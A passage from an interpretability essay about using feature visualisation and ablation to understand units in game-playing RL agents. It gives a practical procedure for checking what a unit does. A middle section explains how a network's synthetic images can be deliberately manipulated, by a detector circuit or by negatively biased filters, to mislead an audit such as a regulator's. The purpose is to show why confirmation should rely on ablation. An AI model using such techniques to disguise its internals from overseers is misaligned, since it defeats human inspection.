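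A label can thus describe a feature correctly and still leave out much of how the agent does the job. Here, the buzzsaw detector accounts for less than half of the agent's buzzsaw avoidance, so someone who found it, by whatever method, would be wrong to assume that the agent avoids buzzsaws mainly through that detector.

### One image, several meanings

Even a perfect search produces only one image, but a unit can respond to more than one thing. For example, the CoinRun feature that detects coins also responds to the white square that appears when the agent runs right at full speed.

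Suppose such a unit responds with 10 to a coin and 9 to the white square. The search may end at the coin, the higher peak, and produce an image with no trace of the square. That image would correctly show what activates the unit most. But a coin appears only at the end of a level, while the agent runs right for much of the game, so most of the unit's activity during play would reflect the agent's speed.

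Repeating the search from different random images helps only if some of them lead to the other peak. Starting from recorded observations is likely to work better, because some of those already contain the white square.

The results of ablation are also harder to interpret when a unit has several meanings. If an agent collects fewer coins after losing this unit, it may no longer detect coins, or it may misjudge its speed when it jumps. To tell which, one can paint over only the coin or only the speed marker in the observation and see which change alters the action probabilities in the same way as removing the unit.

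### Images that someone has manipulated

Geirhos and colleagues showed that the developer of an image classifier can choose what its synthetic images look like with almost no effect on what the classifier does. Their method adds a detector that distinguishes real photographs from inputs generated during activation maximisation. The two are easy to tell apart because activation maximisation starts from noise and never reaches anything that looks like a photograph.

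Say that F is the original unit for "feather", D is a unit for "donut", and E is the detector, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the manipulated unit A works as follows:

$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

With k = 100, a photograph of a feather might give F = 8 and D = 1. Then B is 0 and C is 8, so A responds just as the feather unit would. During the search, E is 0, so C stays at 0 and A equals D. The gradient therefore comes entirely from the donut unit, and the search produces an image of a donut.

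Geirhos and colleagues built this circuit into the last layer of Inception-V1 and gave each class the synthetic image of another class. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector was right in 99.49% of cases. With a small change, they could make the units' synthetic images show any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

A second method needs no detector. It works because synthetic images usually excite a unit far more than photographs do. The researchers added filters to one layer of a residual network, with biases so negative that the filters stay inactive for every ordinary photograph. Only the extreme activations produced during an image search activate them, and they then determine which image the search produces. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

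Both methods require access to the network's weights. Geirhos and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company hides something from a regulator whose audit relies on synthetic images, though they think this is rarely plausible. They mainly wanted to prove that a network's synthetic images can be independent of its behaviour.

The same trick should work on a game-playing agent, probably more easily. Frames from one game vary much less than photographs, so a detector could distinguish game frames from noise with few errors. A search restricted to a generator's frames would be harder to fool, because those frames resemble the game from the start. Patches from recorded play avoid the detector altogether, but Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have manipulated natural examples too. Ablation during play is a sounder check against this particular trick because it uses no synthetic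 input.

### A checking procedure

Geirhos and colleagues advise using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. For an agent, one could put that into practice as follows:

1. Repeat the search from several starting images, including recorded observations, and on several agents trained in the same way.
2. Run it with the same settings on an untrained copy of the network. Dai and colleagues included untrained networks when they compared weights, but a comparison of images needs them just as much.
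3. Measure the unit's response to the synthetic image and to a few thousand observations. If the synthetic image gives 50 and nothing in play gives more than 4, the image lies far outside the unit's normal range. Then look at patches from the whole range of responses.
4. Write down which failures should become more common without the unit, and which should not.
5. Hold the unit at its average response and let the agent play. Do the same with other units in the layer for comparison, and repeat the largest effects on new episodes, because the biggest of 64 drops is partly luck.
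6. Edit the suspected object out of some observations and see whether the agent's action probabilities change as they did when the unit was off.

A good test would be to disable the Rainbow unit that responds most when the submarine in Seaquest is about to explode. If the agent relies on this unit to surface in time, disabling it should cause more deaths from suffocation but about the same number from collisions with enemies. If suffocation caused 10% of the intact agent's deaths and 20% of the altered agent's, recording about 200 deaths for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

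The prediction could well fail. Another unit may also track the oxygen meter, in which case one would have to remove both to see an effect. Or the unit may respond too late, when the submarine is about to explode and may not have time to reach the surface. The unit might then lower the predicted return of every action equally, which would leave the agent's choice unchanged. It would have no effect on play, despite its clear image and matching patches.

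In their Crafter experiment with diamonds and pickaxes, Naderi and colleagues made the kind of edit described in step 6, but they measured its effect on the value estimate, not on the agent's choices. To show that the agent behaves differently when it has the pickaxe, one would need to compare its action probabilities across the same four versions of each state.
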